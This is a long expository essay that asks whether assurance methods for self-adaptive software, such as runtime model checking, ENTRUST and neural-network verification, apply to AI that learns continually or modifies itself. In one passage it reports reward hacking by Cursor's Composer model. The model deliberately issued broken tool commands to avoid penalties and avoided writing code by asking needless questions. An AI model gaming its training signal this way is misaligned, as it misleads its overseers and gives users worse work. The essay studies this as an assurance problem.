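# Whether assurance methods for self-adaptive software work for AI that modifies itself or keeps learning

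## Self-adaptive software and AI that changes after deployment

Self-adaptive software monitors itself and its surroundings while it runs, and changes its own configuration to keep meeting its goals. For example, a web service may start extra servers when traffic rises. Weyns, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems*, trace one root of the field to the early 2000s, when IBM warned that computing systems were growing too complex for people to manage. IBM launched an initiative called autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system. Engineers normally test a program before release, but a program that later reconfigures itself may end up running in a form that nobody tested. Much of the research in the two decades since IBM's initiative has therefore looked for ways to show that the software still meets its requirements after each change. The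 evidence and argument used to show this are called assurance.

Some AI systems also change after deployment. A model may keep learning from new data (continual learning), and an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, may edit its own instructions, code or training procedure (self-modification). As with self-adaptive software, evidence from before a change may not describe the system after it. Engineers of self-adaptive software have several methods for dealing with this problem: checks of each configuration against a formal model, limits on outputs with a trusted fallback, rules for reusing old evidence, procedures for approving updates, independent checkers, and written safety arguments that they keep current. Whether these methods work for such AI is an open question, because engineers designed most of them for software whose possible changes they had listed beforehand.

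### The feedback loop

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) divides a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work for users. The managing system is a feedback loop that observes the managed system and its environment and reconfigures the managed system when needed. People can take part in the loop's decisions, or watch from outside and step in only when something goes wrong.

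Their running example is a small wireless sensor network. Battery-powered devices called motes measure things such as temperature or the presence of people, and relay their readings by radio from mote to mote to a central gateway. Interference varies with the weather. The network must keep the loss of data packets below a threshold while making the batteries last as long as possible. It can adjust only the motes' transmission power, which can be minimum, medium or maximum. Higher power loses fewer packets but drains the batteries faster.

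The standard description of the loop comes from a 2003 article by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists its four functions as monitor, analyse, plan and execute, which together with their shared knowledge give the abbreviation MAPE-K. In the sensor network, monitoring collects the interference level, the throughput that users currently demand and the present power setting. Analysis compares these with the goals and estimates what each of the three settings would deliver. Planning takes the best option and works out the steps of the change, and execution sends the new setting to the motes. The shared knowledge holds the measurements, the goals and the runtime models, which are formal descriptions of the system or its surroundings that the software keeps up to date and uses to predict the effect of a change.

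Weyns and Andersson follow the network through a series of changes. At first, users need 5 packets a second and interference is light, at −5 decibels (on their scale, a more negative number means heavier interference). Minimum power is enough, and the network will last five to eight years. Demand then rises to 20 packets a second. Analysis shows that either medium or maximum power would be enough, and the loop selects medium because the network then lasts three to five years instead of one to three. Interference then worsens to −20 decibels, and only maximum power is enough. When demand falls back to 5 packets a second, the loop returns to medium, and when interference eases to −10 decibels, it returns to minimum.

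Each of those choices depends on estimates from the analysis step. If the estimate for medium power is wrong, the loop will pick the wrong setting even if every component works as designed. Much of the field's assurance work therefore focuses on these estimates, often using formal models to check configurations.

### The operational design domain

Each power setting works over some range of conditions and fails outside it. To make this exact, Weyns and Andersson borrow a concept from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of road types, speeds and environmental conditions in which its designers meant it to drive. For software in general, Weyns and Andersson define the domain as the conditions for which engineers built the system: its requirements R, its constraints B and its context C. They describe each situation as a working point (u, c), where c is the context,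 such as an interference level, and u is the utility that the system provides there, such as packets per second. With U as the set of utility levels, the domain is the set of working points that satisfy the design conditions:

ODD = {(u, c) : (u, c) satisfies (R, B, C), with c in C and u in U}

The sensor network's domain extends to 30 packets a second when interference is between 0 and −10 decibels, and narrows to 10 packets a second at −30 decibels. Each power setting covers one region of the domain, and the regions overlap and together cover all of it.

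In this vocabulary, adaptation is movement from one region of the domain to another. Evolution changes the domain itself, usually by extending it. Suppose the network's owners want 40 packets a second at interference levels down to −20 decibels. No power setting provides that, so someone has to add a new mechanism, such as the ability to switch radio frequencies. Weyns and Andersson write the domain after evolution as the union of the old domain and a new region, ODD_e, which they call the evolution target. Tools now automate much of the work of building and releasing software, but people still do most of the work of evolution.

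This scheme is harder to apply to learning components. Weyns and Andersson hold that all software, including neural networks, has an operational design domain, whether or not anyone has written it down. But the boundary of a neural network's domain is hard to find. Tests provide evidence only about the parts of the domain they cover, and a trained network will produce an output even for inputs quite unlike its training data, with a precision that nobody can fully guarantee. An engineer can tell at once whether a proposed change to the sensor network is adaptation or evolution. If nobody has identified the boundary of a neural network's domain, a change to its weights could be either, and the engineer may learn which only afterwards.

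The union is also optimistic for learning, since it keeps the old region whole. Weyns and Andersson acknowledge that evolution can alter or remove regions, but in ordinary software a developer usually does that on purpose. Neural networks that train on new data often lose earlier abilities without anyone intending it, so a single update can add one region to the domain and lose part of another. Weyns and colleagues name this effect, catastrophic forgetting, as a key challenge for lifelong learning (their term for continual learning).

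### Four steps of change

Phrases like "a system that changes itself" cover everything from turning up a radio to rewriting a training algorithm. For assurance it helps to sort changes by what they may alter:

1. switching among listed configurations;
2. tuning parameters inside a fixed structure;
3. updating a model's weights without a preset bound;
4. rewriting the agent's own code or learning procedure.

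The sensor network belongs at step 1. Its list of configurations can be long. If ten motes each had their own choice of three power levels, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Checking a long list takes a lot of computation, but every form the system can ever take is listed before it starts.

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program is an example of step 2. It scored board positions with a formula and improved by adjusting the formula's coefficients as it played. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) class it as an advanced learning system, not a self-improving one, because its architecture and learning algorithm stayed fixed. Nobody could have tested every combination of coefficients, but Samuel knew what each term of the formula measured, and a bad coefficient could do no more harm than losing a game.

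Steps 2 and 3 both change numbers inside a fixed architecture, but they differ in what anyone can say about those numbers beforehand. A large language model has billions of weights, and its designers assigned no meaning to any one of them. A round of training may change them all and affect any part of the model's behaviour. One example is Composer, the coding model in the programming tool Cursor. In 2026 its developers described a procedure that adjusts all the model's weights based on how users react to its work.

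EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, is an early example of step 4. The program stored its heuristics (rules of thumb for solving problems) as objects in the programming language Lisp, so that it could generate, modify and test heuristics itself. Ren and colleagues repeat Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the outputs and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. More recent research systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, rewrite the code of agents that run on language models.

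The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical design and an extreme case of step 4. It may change any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward. In theory, this is an assurance method that needs no human. However, the proof covers only reward, so it doesn't protect a requirement that the designers left out of the reward.

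Ren and colleagues also provide a notation for modern agents that helps place less obvious changes on the scale. They write an agent's configuration at time t as A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, the software around the model (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Only lasting changes to θ or Σ count as self-improvement. What a model picks up during a single conversation is stored in a temporary state, which normally disappears when the task ends, leaving the configuration unchanged.

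A change to θ is step 3, and new control logic is step 4. Memory is harder to classify. When an agent saves notes for its future sessions, its weights and code stay the same. But no list limits what the notes may contain, and Ren and colleagues observe that changes to the scaffold can substantially alter an agent's effective behaviour. Stored notes are therefore closest to step 3, with the practical advantage that a person can read and delete them. A new program that the agent saves for its own later use is step 4. Developers may call either one a "skill", so an assurance engineer has to find out which they mean. Ren and colleagues define a skill as a reusable update that an agent can keep as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, weights or control logic.

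### Deployed AI in late 2026

Most large language models that the public uses do not learn from that use in any lasting way. The developer trains, tests and releases a named version, and the weights stay fixed until the next release. Conversations with users may become training data for a later version, but that version goes through its own testing.

Change through memory is now a commercial feature. In May 2026 Anthropic announced "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Dreaming is a scheduled process that runs between working sessions. It reviews past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes or preferences that a team shares, and reorganises the memory accordingly. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers can let the process update the memory automatically or have a person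 review the changes first. This setting determines whether the updates pass through a gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects an update before it takes effect.

Updating weights from live use is rarer among language models. A well-documented case is Cursor's procedure for Composer, which Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, dates to March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Cursor serves the current version of the model to users and collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from their interactions with it. Software converts users' reactions into reward signals, and the training system calculates how to adjust all the weights. Cursor then runs a set of evaluations on the new version to check for significant regressions,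 and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so several versions can reach users in one day.

The cycles are short so that nearly all the training data comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users. The updates to Composer 1.5 raised the rate at which the model's edits survived in users' code by 2.28 percent, and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent and delay by 10.3 percent.

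Jackson and colleagues also report two failures. At first, the training pipeline discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty on a task it was likely to fail by issuing a broken command, and training taught it to do so deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as negative. In the second failure, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid lowering its score by not writing code. Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

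Jackson and colleagues argue that this sort of reward hacking is harder to sustain with real users than in simulated training, because people who want their work done will not put up with it. That argument is persuasive for faults that users notice right away, such as needless questions, but a user may be happy for months with working code that has a security hole.

Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November and kept the agent harness, or scaffold, that had made it popular. The five-hour cycle is therefore best read as a description of the product in March.

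Outside language models, continual learning suits factories because product lines change while old products stay in production. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) announced a continual-learning feature from MVTec, a maker of machine-vision software, for adapting models to changing production environments. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on maintenance data from Bosch that covered 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting the earlier ones, and the machines produced too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This result shows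 a strong economic motive for continual learning, but the experiment used recorded data and did not test how a model would behave when it updates itself on a running line.

### How far the two kinds of system really differ

It would be easy to conclude that self-adaptive software changes in predictable ways and AI does not. Practice on both sides is messier.

Learning has been part of the feedback loop for some time. Li and colleagues survey possible uses of generative models in every function of the loop: language models that turn raw logs into structured data for monitoring, groups of language-model agents that plan together, models that control robots directly, and models that build or refine the shared knowledge. Some of these uses already exist in research. One project they cite uses language models to analyse a situation and generate adaptation plans, and another uses them to change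 the configuration and deployment of faulty microservices, the small programs that together make up many web services. Where such a system falls on the scale depends on what the planner may alter, regardless of the technology it uses. If a language model can only choose among three power settings, the network stays at step 1. If it may also write new control code, the system moves to step 4.

Some researchers also want systems to handle changes that their designers did not foresee. Weyns and colleagues concede that current computing systems cannot do this, and propose "self-evolving" systems that could, with lifelong learning as one building block. In Weyns and Andersson's version, when a detector finds that conditions have left the operational design domain, the system switches to a safe state. An evolutionary engine then tries out new designs in a sandbox, using a catalogue of components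 that come with data sheets. If the sensor network's owners asked for 20 to 40 packets a second at interference between 0 and −20 decibels, the engine could find a radio module rated on its data sheet for up to 50 packets a second at down to −30 decibels, test it, and install it. Weyns and Andersson call their architecture explorative and in parts speculative. But its evolution target specifies beforehand which working points the new design must cover, which gives the engine a criterion for stopping. Composer's training has no such target, only a reward signal that shows whether one version did better than another.

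A model with fixed weights between releases changes less often than much ordinary software. Weyns and colleagues put the release cycles of today's software companies at anywhere from hours to a few weeks, so Composer's five hours is near the fast end of that range. In a conventional release, a developer wrote the change for a reason and a colleague can read it, but new weights come with no such explanation, so a reviewer has to rely on test results alone.

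These cases weaken the contrast between self-adaptive software and AI that changes after deployment, and suggest that it is more useful to distinguish between kinds of change. For example, a frozen language model with an approved release every few months poses fewer new assurance problems than a hypothetical self-evolving sensor network would.

### What it means for an assurance method to transfer

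Weyns and Andersson come close to defining assurance when they require their evolutionary engine to collect "sufficient evidence that the system will behave as intended", by which they mean that it will provide the required utility in the given context under the given constraints. Evidence can be sufficient only if someone has already stated the utility, bounded the context and written down the constraints.

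The vocabulary of self-adaptation fits Composer almost perfectly. Cursor's software monitors user reactions and analyses them to produce rewards. The training system plans a change to the weights, and the deployment system executes it. In the standard diagram, the model would be the managed system and the training pipeline the managing system. This does not show that the assurance methods work for Composer, because a method's conclusions are justified only if its premises are true.

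The comparison of power settings in the sensor network supports the claim that the network will meet its goals if four conditions hold: the list of settings is complete, the runtime models predict each setting's effects well enough, the system can measure the quantities its goals refer to, and nothing changes the managing system without the engineers' knowledge. The first condition fails for Composer because a new version does not exist, and so cannot be listed, until training produces it. The second also fails. Cursor's evaluations are useful, but they measure a sample of the new version's behaviour after the weights have changed and do not predict what a change will do. The third is doubtful because user satisfaction is hard to measure, and the broken tool commands show that a substitute measure can differ greatly from it. Only the fourth holds reasonably well, since people at Cursor, not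 the model, changed the reward.

The test should require a premise to hold only well enough for the particular claim it supports. A claim about packet loss in a building can tolerate more error than one about a vehicle's brakes. Weyns and Andersson admit that in many practical systems the boundaries of the domain include known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and engineers rely on such systems anyway.

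Engineers can sometimes restore a missing premise by restricting the system. A company could, for example, train twenty versions of a model, test each at length, and let the deployed product switch among them as conditions change. The list of possible versions would then be complete, so the methods for step 1 could be applied. However, the product could no longer learn anything from its users until the company had trained and tested another version.

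## Checking each configuration against a model

When a system can only switch among listed configurations, engineers can have it check every option before it uses one. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that updates the numbers in its runtime model after each round of monitoring. The system then uses the model to compute whether each configuration would meet the requirements, discards those that would not, and chooses the best of the rest. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) reports that researchers have studied formal checking at runtime more than any other way to provide guarantees for self-adaptive systems.

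### A message over two links

The following example uses invented numbers. A sensor sends messages by radio to a relay, which passes them on to a gateway. At least 90% of the messages must reach the gateway. The radios can use low, medium or high power, and lower power saves battery.

The model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. The probabilities of the moves out of a state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on how the system reached it. Here a message can be in four states: at the sensor, at the relay, delivered or lost. If each link works with probability p, the message moves from the sensor to the relay with probability p and is lost with probability 1 − p. The same probabilities apply between the relay and the gateway, so the message is delivered with probability p × p.

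Engineers write the requirement in probabilistic temporal logic, a notation for statements about how likely a system is to reach or avoid certain states over time:

P≥0.9 [ F delivered ]

F stands for "eventually", so the formula requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the message eventually reaches the state labelled "delivered". Other operators express "always" and "until". A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, takes the chain and the formula and calculates the probability from all the chain's states and moves.

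| Power | Success per link | Messages delivered | Meets 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 81.0% | No |
| Medium | 0.96 | 92.2% | Yes |
| High | 0.99 | 98.0% | Yes |

The system discards low power and chooses medium, the lower of the two settings that pass. If interference then cut the success rate at medium power to 0.93 per link and left high power unaffected, medium power would deliver only 86.5% of messages, and the system would have to switch to high.

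### Keeping the numbers current

The system can respond to the interference only if its model changes too. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) describes a "causal connection" between a runtime model and the running system. Through this connection, observations of the system can update the model, and a change to the model can cause the system to adapt.

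A common way to update the probabilities is Bayesian learning, which combines an earlier estimate with new observations. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give the usual rule. Engineers start with an estimate p₀ and a weight n₀, the number of observations that they consider the estimate to be worth. After n further attempts, of which k succeed, the rule amounts to:

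new estimate = (n₀ × p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose the estimated success rate at medium power is 0.96, with a weight of 200, and the true rate drops to 0.93. After 100 more attempts, 93 of them successful, the estimate is still 0.95. Two links in series need a rate of about 0.949 each to deliver 90% of messages, and the estimate takes about 122 attempts to fall below 0.949. With a weight of 20 it would take only about 13, but a few unlucky losses could then trigger an unnecessary switch.

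Experts often find it hard to supply the starting estimates. As Gerasimou and Zhao point out, someone who knows a fruit-picking robot well may know how often it completes its task, but not the probability of a particular move in a Markov chain. Their method infers the probabilities of the moves from overall figures such as the completion rate.

### What the proof establishes

Calinescu and colleagues express the guarantee as a short formula, which they take from earlier work by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson on software requirements:

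S, D ⊨ R

S is the specification of the software, D is a set of assumptions about the world it runs in, and R is the requirements. The formula means that if S and D hold, R must hold too. In the message example, S includes the power setting, D the success rates of the links, and R the 90% rule. Interference changes D, so the system has to find a new S that makes the formula true again.

Their own example is a medical-assistance system built from other companies' services. One service analyses patients' data, and 12% of successful analyses require an alarm, which a second service sends. One requirement is that at most 0.5% of analyses lead to a failed alarm. If the alarm service fails with probability x and the analysis service with probability y, the probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm is (1 − y) × 0.12 × x. At the initial failure rates of 4% for alarms and 0.15% for analyses,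 this is 0.48%, just inside the limit. If alarm failures rose to 5%, it would be 0.6%, and the system would have to look for another alarm service.

Patients can also trigger alarms themselves, and when one of these fails, the estimate of x rises too. Calinescu and colleagues observe that the system can therefore predict a violation of the requirement before any alarm that follows an analysis has failed. The formula also saves time because a model checker can derive it once, before deployment, and the running system then only has to insert the latest failure rates.

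Calinescu and colleagues write that runtime verification can give "irrefutable proof" that a new configuration complies with its requirements. But the proof is conditional, because it assumes D.

### ENTRUST

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) gives the most complete account of the method in use. The methodology it describes, ENTRUST, has five stages up to deployment and two during operation. Engineers first build models of the controller (the managing system) and incomplete models of the managed system and its environment, leaving quantities that nobody can know yet as parameters. They verify the controller, fill in the parts of the assurance case that this evidence supports, assemble the controller, and deploy the system. During operation, the system fills in the parameters, checks its configurations and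 adapts. After each change, it adds the new evidence to the assurance case.

ENTRUST therefore checks the controller as well as the configurations. Engineers model the controller as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and use the model checker UPPAAL to verify nine general properties. For example, the controller must never deadlock, and whenever the system violates its requirements, the controller must eventually produce a plan. The deployed system runs these verified models directly, which avoids the errors that engineers could introduce by translating them into code. The software that runs the models has been tested but not proved correct.

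One of the two case studies is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same thing, such as water salinity. The controller can switch each sensor on or off and change the vehicle's speed. For every 10 metres travelled, the vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules. Among the configurations that meet both requirements, the controller must choose the one with the lowest weighted combination of energy use and slowness. If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change, it must stop the vehicle. Seven combinations of active sensors and 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second give 147 configurations to check.

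In one test the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. At that speed the two sensors could now take only about 18 measurements per 10 metres, too few even if every one was accurate. The controller checked all 147 configurations and switched to sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second, for which the model predicted 21 accurate measurements per 10 metres. If the vehicle had kept its original configuration, it would have taken only 13.

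The other case study is a prototype of a currency-trading system that a European brokerage uses. It combines six services, such as market monitoring and order placement, and can choose between two versions of each, which gives 64 configurations. At least 90% of runs must finish successfully, and the services' total response time must not exceed five seconds. The controller picks the configuration that meets these requirements with the lowest combination of price and time. If it finds no such configuration within two seconds, the system skips the order step so that it does not trade on stale data.

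During the tests, the reliability of the market-monitoring service fell from 0.976 to 0.9, and the controller replaced it with a version rated at 0.995. That raised the reliability of the whole system enough for the controller to also switch to a faster but slightly less reliable version of a different service. It could find this combination only because it checked whole configurations rather than just the market-monitoring service.

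The controller made the right choice in every change scenario that Calinescu and colleagues ran. They also ran 30 experiments each for vehicles with three, four, five and six sensors, using random cost weights and energy figures. The controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

Verifying the controller before deployment took less than 12 minutes for each property. On a laptop, the full set of runtime checks took under 1.5 seconds for the vehicle (less than 10 milliseconds per configuration) and under 2 seconds for the trading system (less than 30 milliseconds per configuration). But the time grew exponentially with the number of sensors and service versions, and Calinescu and colleagues judge their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

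These results are good evidence that the controller reasons correctly and quickly enough from its models. They are weaker evidence that the models would match a real ocean or a live market, because the researchers simulated the changes themselves. ENTRUST also assumes that the managed system works correctly and has the right requirements.

### Controllers that a language model writes

In both case studies, engineers knew every configuration beforehand. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to controllers written by a large language model, which nobody has listed beforehand.

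Their main test uses a simulated robot that must visit three places on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move has a 70% chance of going as intended and a 15% chance of slipping to each side. The robot must have at least an 80% chance of reaching each place and at least a 70% chance of avoiding the obstacle on each leg of the route. Each run may use a new map.

The language model writes a controller as an ordered list of rules. One rule, for instance, allows any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal, does not hit a wall and cannot slip into the obstacle's path. PRISM combines the rules with a model of the map and computes the worst case for each requirement. If the current rule list passes on the new map, the system keeps it. If not, the system tries the others in its library, and if all of those fail, the language model writes a new one. PRISM's results show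 where and why a rule list failed, and the language model can use them to revise the rules. If no list passes, the system postpones the run.

Rules from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, passed about 91% of the checks on random test maps and 89% on maps with a regular layout. Controllers trained with reinforcement learning passed 77% and 60%. Without feedback and repair, the language model's first attempts passed, on average, on only half of the random maps they were written for and 37% of the regular ones. The system can use a model this unreliable because it never deploys a rule list that has failed the check.

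Checking a stored rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and generating a new one took 808. In three hand-picked sequences totaling 36 runs, stored rule lists were enough for 30 or 31 runs, depending on the starting library, and new ones raised that to 34 or 35. The method did worse on a version of Pac-Man that allowed little room for error. The system tried 13 times to generate a rule list for the longer games, and each time it failed and postponed the run.

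This work shows that engineers do not need a complete list of configurations, as long as each new one comes in a form that the checker can analyse. Learning does not in itself prevent this kind of check. Arya and colleagues applied it to the reinforcement-learning controllers, although these were small neural networks with 5,400 to 7,800 parameters. The check worked because the model of each map had a finite number of states, so the checker only needed to know what the controller would do in each. But PRISM also needed a model of the robot's world to check the controllers against, and people wrote that model, including the probability that the robot slips and the route of the obstacle.

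### The premises

The four conditions for the sensor network's comparison of settings apply here too, in a more general form. Formal checking also needs a requirement written as a formula and enough time, which makes six premises:

1. The options form a finite list, or a family that engineers can describe with parameters or in a formal language.
2. The model predicts the effects of each option accurately enough.
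3. Engineers can write the requirement as a formula.
4. Observations keep the model current.
5. There is enough time to finish the check.
6. The checker itself does not change.

Weyns and Iftikhar allow for a "potentially high number" of configurations, but engineers must divide continuous settings into steps, as they did with the underwater vehicle's speed. A 2025 survey, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describes methods that check a whole family of configurations together to avoid repeating work the configurations have in common.

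Accurate prediction is hardest for options not in use. While the radios in the message example run at medium power, they collect no direct evidence about high power. The system needs either a reliable rule that relates interference to success at each power level, or occasional trials. The underwater vehicle used trials, briefly switching on two degraded sensors from time to time to see whether they had recovered. Weyns and Iftikhar assume that engineers know enough about the system and its environment to build such models, and that they know or can find out the probability distributions of the uncertain quantities. They exclude systems containing "entities that pursue their own goals".

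A formula covers only what engineers put into it. The 90% rule in the message example has no deadline, so a message that arrives an hour late still counts as delivered. Engineers can add a time limit if they think of it. A requirement such as "the answer is helpful" is much harder to write as a formula, because the model would need a state that represents helpfulness.

Checking can take too long because the number of states grows rapidly with the size of the system. According to de Lemos, Garlan and colleagues, in *Software Engineering for Self-adaptive Systems*, model checking works in practice only on a high-level abstraction of a system or on one of its components. Cheng and colleagues explain that checking at runtime helps because many quantities that are unknown during development have known values by then. In the message example, the checker has to consider only the current level of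 interference, rather than every level a designer would have had to consider.

Statistical model checking can also save time. Weyns and Iftikhar used it for a network of sensors in a university building in Leuven. The checker simulates the model many times and estimates the probability from the results. In the message example, about 2,800 simulated messages would give the delivery rate at medium power to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. That is enough to distinguish 92.2% from the required 90%, but not 90.2% from 89.8%.

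The last premise is that the check is independent of the system being checked. UPPAAL's results for ENTRUST apply to the controller that the engineers verified, and would no longer hold if the controller rewrote its own planner. In the experiments with Arya and colleagues' robot, the language model could propose any rules, but could not alter the map, the thresholds or PRISM. The system also used a faster, approximate checker to rank candidate rule lists, but only a rigorous check could approve one. PRISM performed that check, and a similar program, Storm, decided the cases in which PRISM's result was inconclusive. Rounding errors in the fast checker could therefore improve a rule list's rank but could not get it approved.

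### How a valid proof can support a false conclusion

Suppose again that interference has cut the success rate at medium power to 0.93 per link, but the model's estimate has fallen only to 0.95. PRISM multiplies 0.95 by 0.95, gets 90.25%, and passes medium power. This correctly proves that a network with those links would meet the requirement, but the real network delivers 86.5% of its messages. A faster or more rigorous checker would give the same answer, because the error is in D.

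More observations will eventually correct that estimate, but a small sample can mislead even when nothing has changed. If 96 of 100 attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.90 to 0.98, which gives a delivery rate between 81% and 97%. A checker will pass medium power if it receives only the figure 0.96, but it cannot do so if it receives the whole range. After 10,000 attempts with the same success rate, the range shrinks to about 0.956 to 0.964, and medium power passes at every value in it.

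Some errors remain however much data the system collects. Suppose both links work 96% of the time, but the relay discards 5% of the messages it receives because its memory sometimes fills up. The Markov chain has no move for a discarded message, so even with perfect measurements of the links, the system would predict a delivery rate of 92.2%. The true rate would be 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 87.6%. Updating the probabilities would not fix the model, because someone has to add the missing move.

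de Lemos and colleagues list simplifying assumptions, model drift and noisy sensors among the sources of uncertainty in self-adaptive systems, and warn that engineers who ignore uncertainty may make claims that their evidence does not support. Weyns and Iftikhar recommend testing or simulating the whole system as well as verifying its models. In the message example, the gateway could simply count arrivals. Out of 500 messages, the model predicts about 39 losses, but with the faulty relay there would be about 62. The count would reveal that something was wrong with the model, though not what, and only after the network had already lost the messages.

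## When no model predicts what the system will do

In the message example, if an engineer discovered that the relay was discarding messages, they could add the missing move to the Markov chain, and the checks would work again. When a system's behaviour comes from learned weights, there may be no chain to repair. A common explanation is that neural networks are black boxes, a phrase that covers three separate obstacles, and a method that removes one may leave the others in place.

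### Three obstacles

One obstacle is that the system could change in too many ways to list. A small neural network might have 13,000 weights. Even if a round of training could only move each weight up one step, down one step or not at all, it would have 3¹³⁰⁰⁰ possible results, a number with more than 6,000 digits. The number of possibilities doesn't by itself make assurance impossible, because engineers can sometimes describe a set that they cannot list. For example, "every weight between 1 and 2" covers more settings than anyone could write down.

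Engineers also lack a compact model that predicts what a change of weights will do. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a network, like a program, follows a precise sequence of instructions. Those instructions describe the network exactly, but the description is as large as the network. In the message example, a single number, the success rate per link, captured everything that mattered about a power setting. Nobody has a comparable summary of a weight change, so the general way to learn its effect is to run or analyse the changed network.

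The remaining obstacle is that some requirements have no formal statement. An engineer can formally specify that a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions must never advise holding course when another aircraft is within a certain distance and closing. The requirement "do not mislead the user" has no such statement, because whether an answer misleads depends on what the user believes after reading it, and those beliefs are not among the system's inputs or outputs.

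The first two obstacles depend on how the system changes:

| Kind of change | Can engineers list or describe the options? | Can a compact model predict the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Switching among listed configurations | Yes | Usually |
| 2. Tuning parameters in a fixed structure | Yes, as ranges | Often, if each parameter has a known meaning |
| 3. Updating weights without a preset bound | No | No |
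| 4. Rewriting code or the learning procedure | Only if new code must take a restricted form | Only if the checker can analyse that form |

A system at any step can lack a formal requirement, because whether one exists depends on the task. A company that switches among twenty frozen chatbots can list all its options but has no formula for honesty. A network that controls a valve and retrains every night is at step 3, yet its requirement may be one line of arithmetic about pressure.

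### What a proof about a neural network covers

Researchers have developed tools that prove facts about a neural network directly from its weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem as follows:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs and ψ is a property of the output. Researchers most often study local robustness, where X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and ψ requires the network to give them all the photograph's correct label. A proof covers the whole set rather than the single image that a test checks.

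The tools work by calculating limits on what each layer can produce. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results together. The final output is therefore 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, records only that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2. Because it doesn't track that both depend on the same inputs, it gives the output a range of −4 to 4. It therefore could not prove that the output stays below 3, although it does. CROWN, another method, tracks how each value depends on the original inputs and would find the exact range.

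When the limits are too loose to settle the question, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The verifier can check these two possibilities separately for one neuron, then split each case again on another neuron, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good tools avoid checking most of them, but verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a verifier that always reaches an answer may need exponential time in the worst case.

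Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, show how far such tools reach. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone returns to a stable state |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about the network's turn advice |
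| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives tiny changes to the image |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the image |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one pixel, several or all |

The tool α,β-CROWN won the competition's regular track, which left out the drone, the vision transformers and VGGNet16. It settled 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. Most problems had time limits of seconds or minutes, so verification is practical for some kinds of network.

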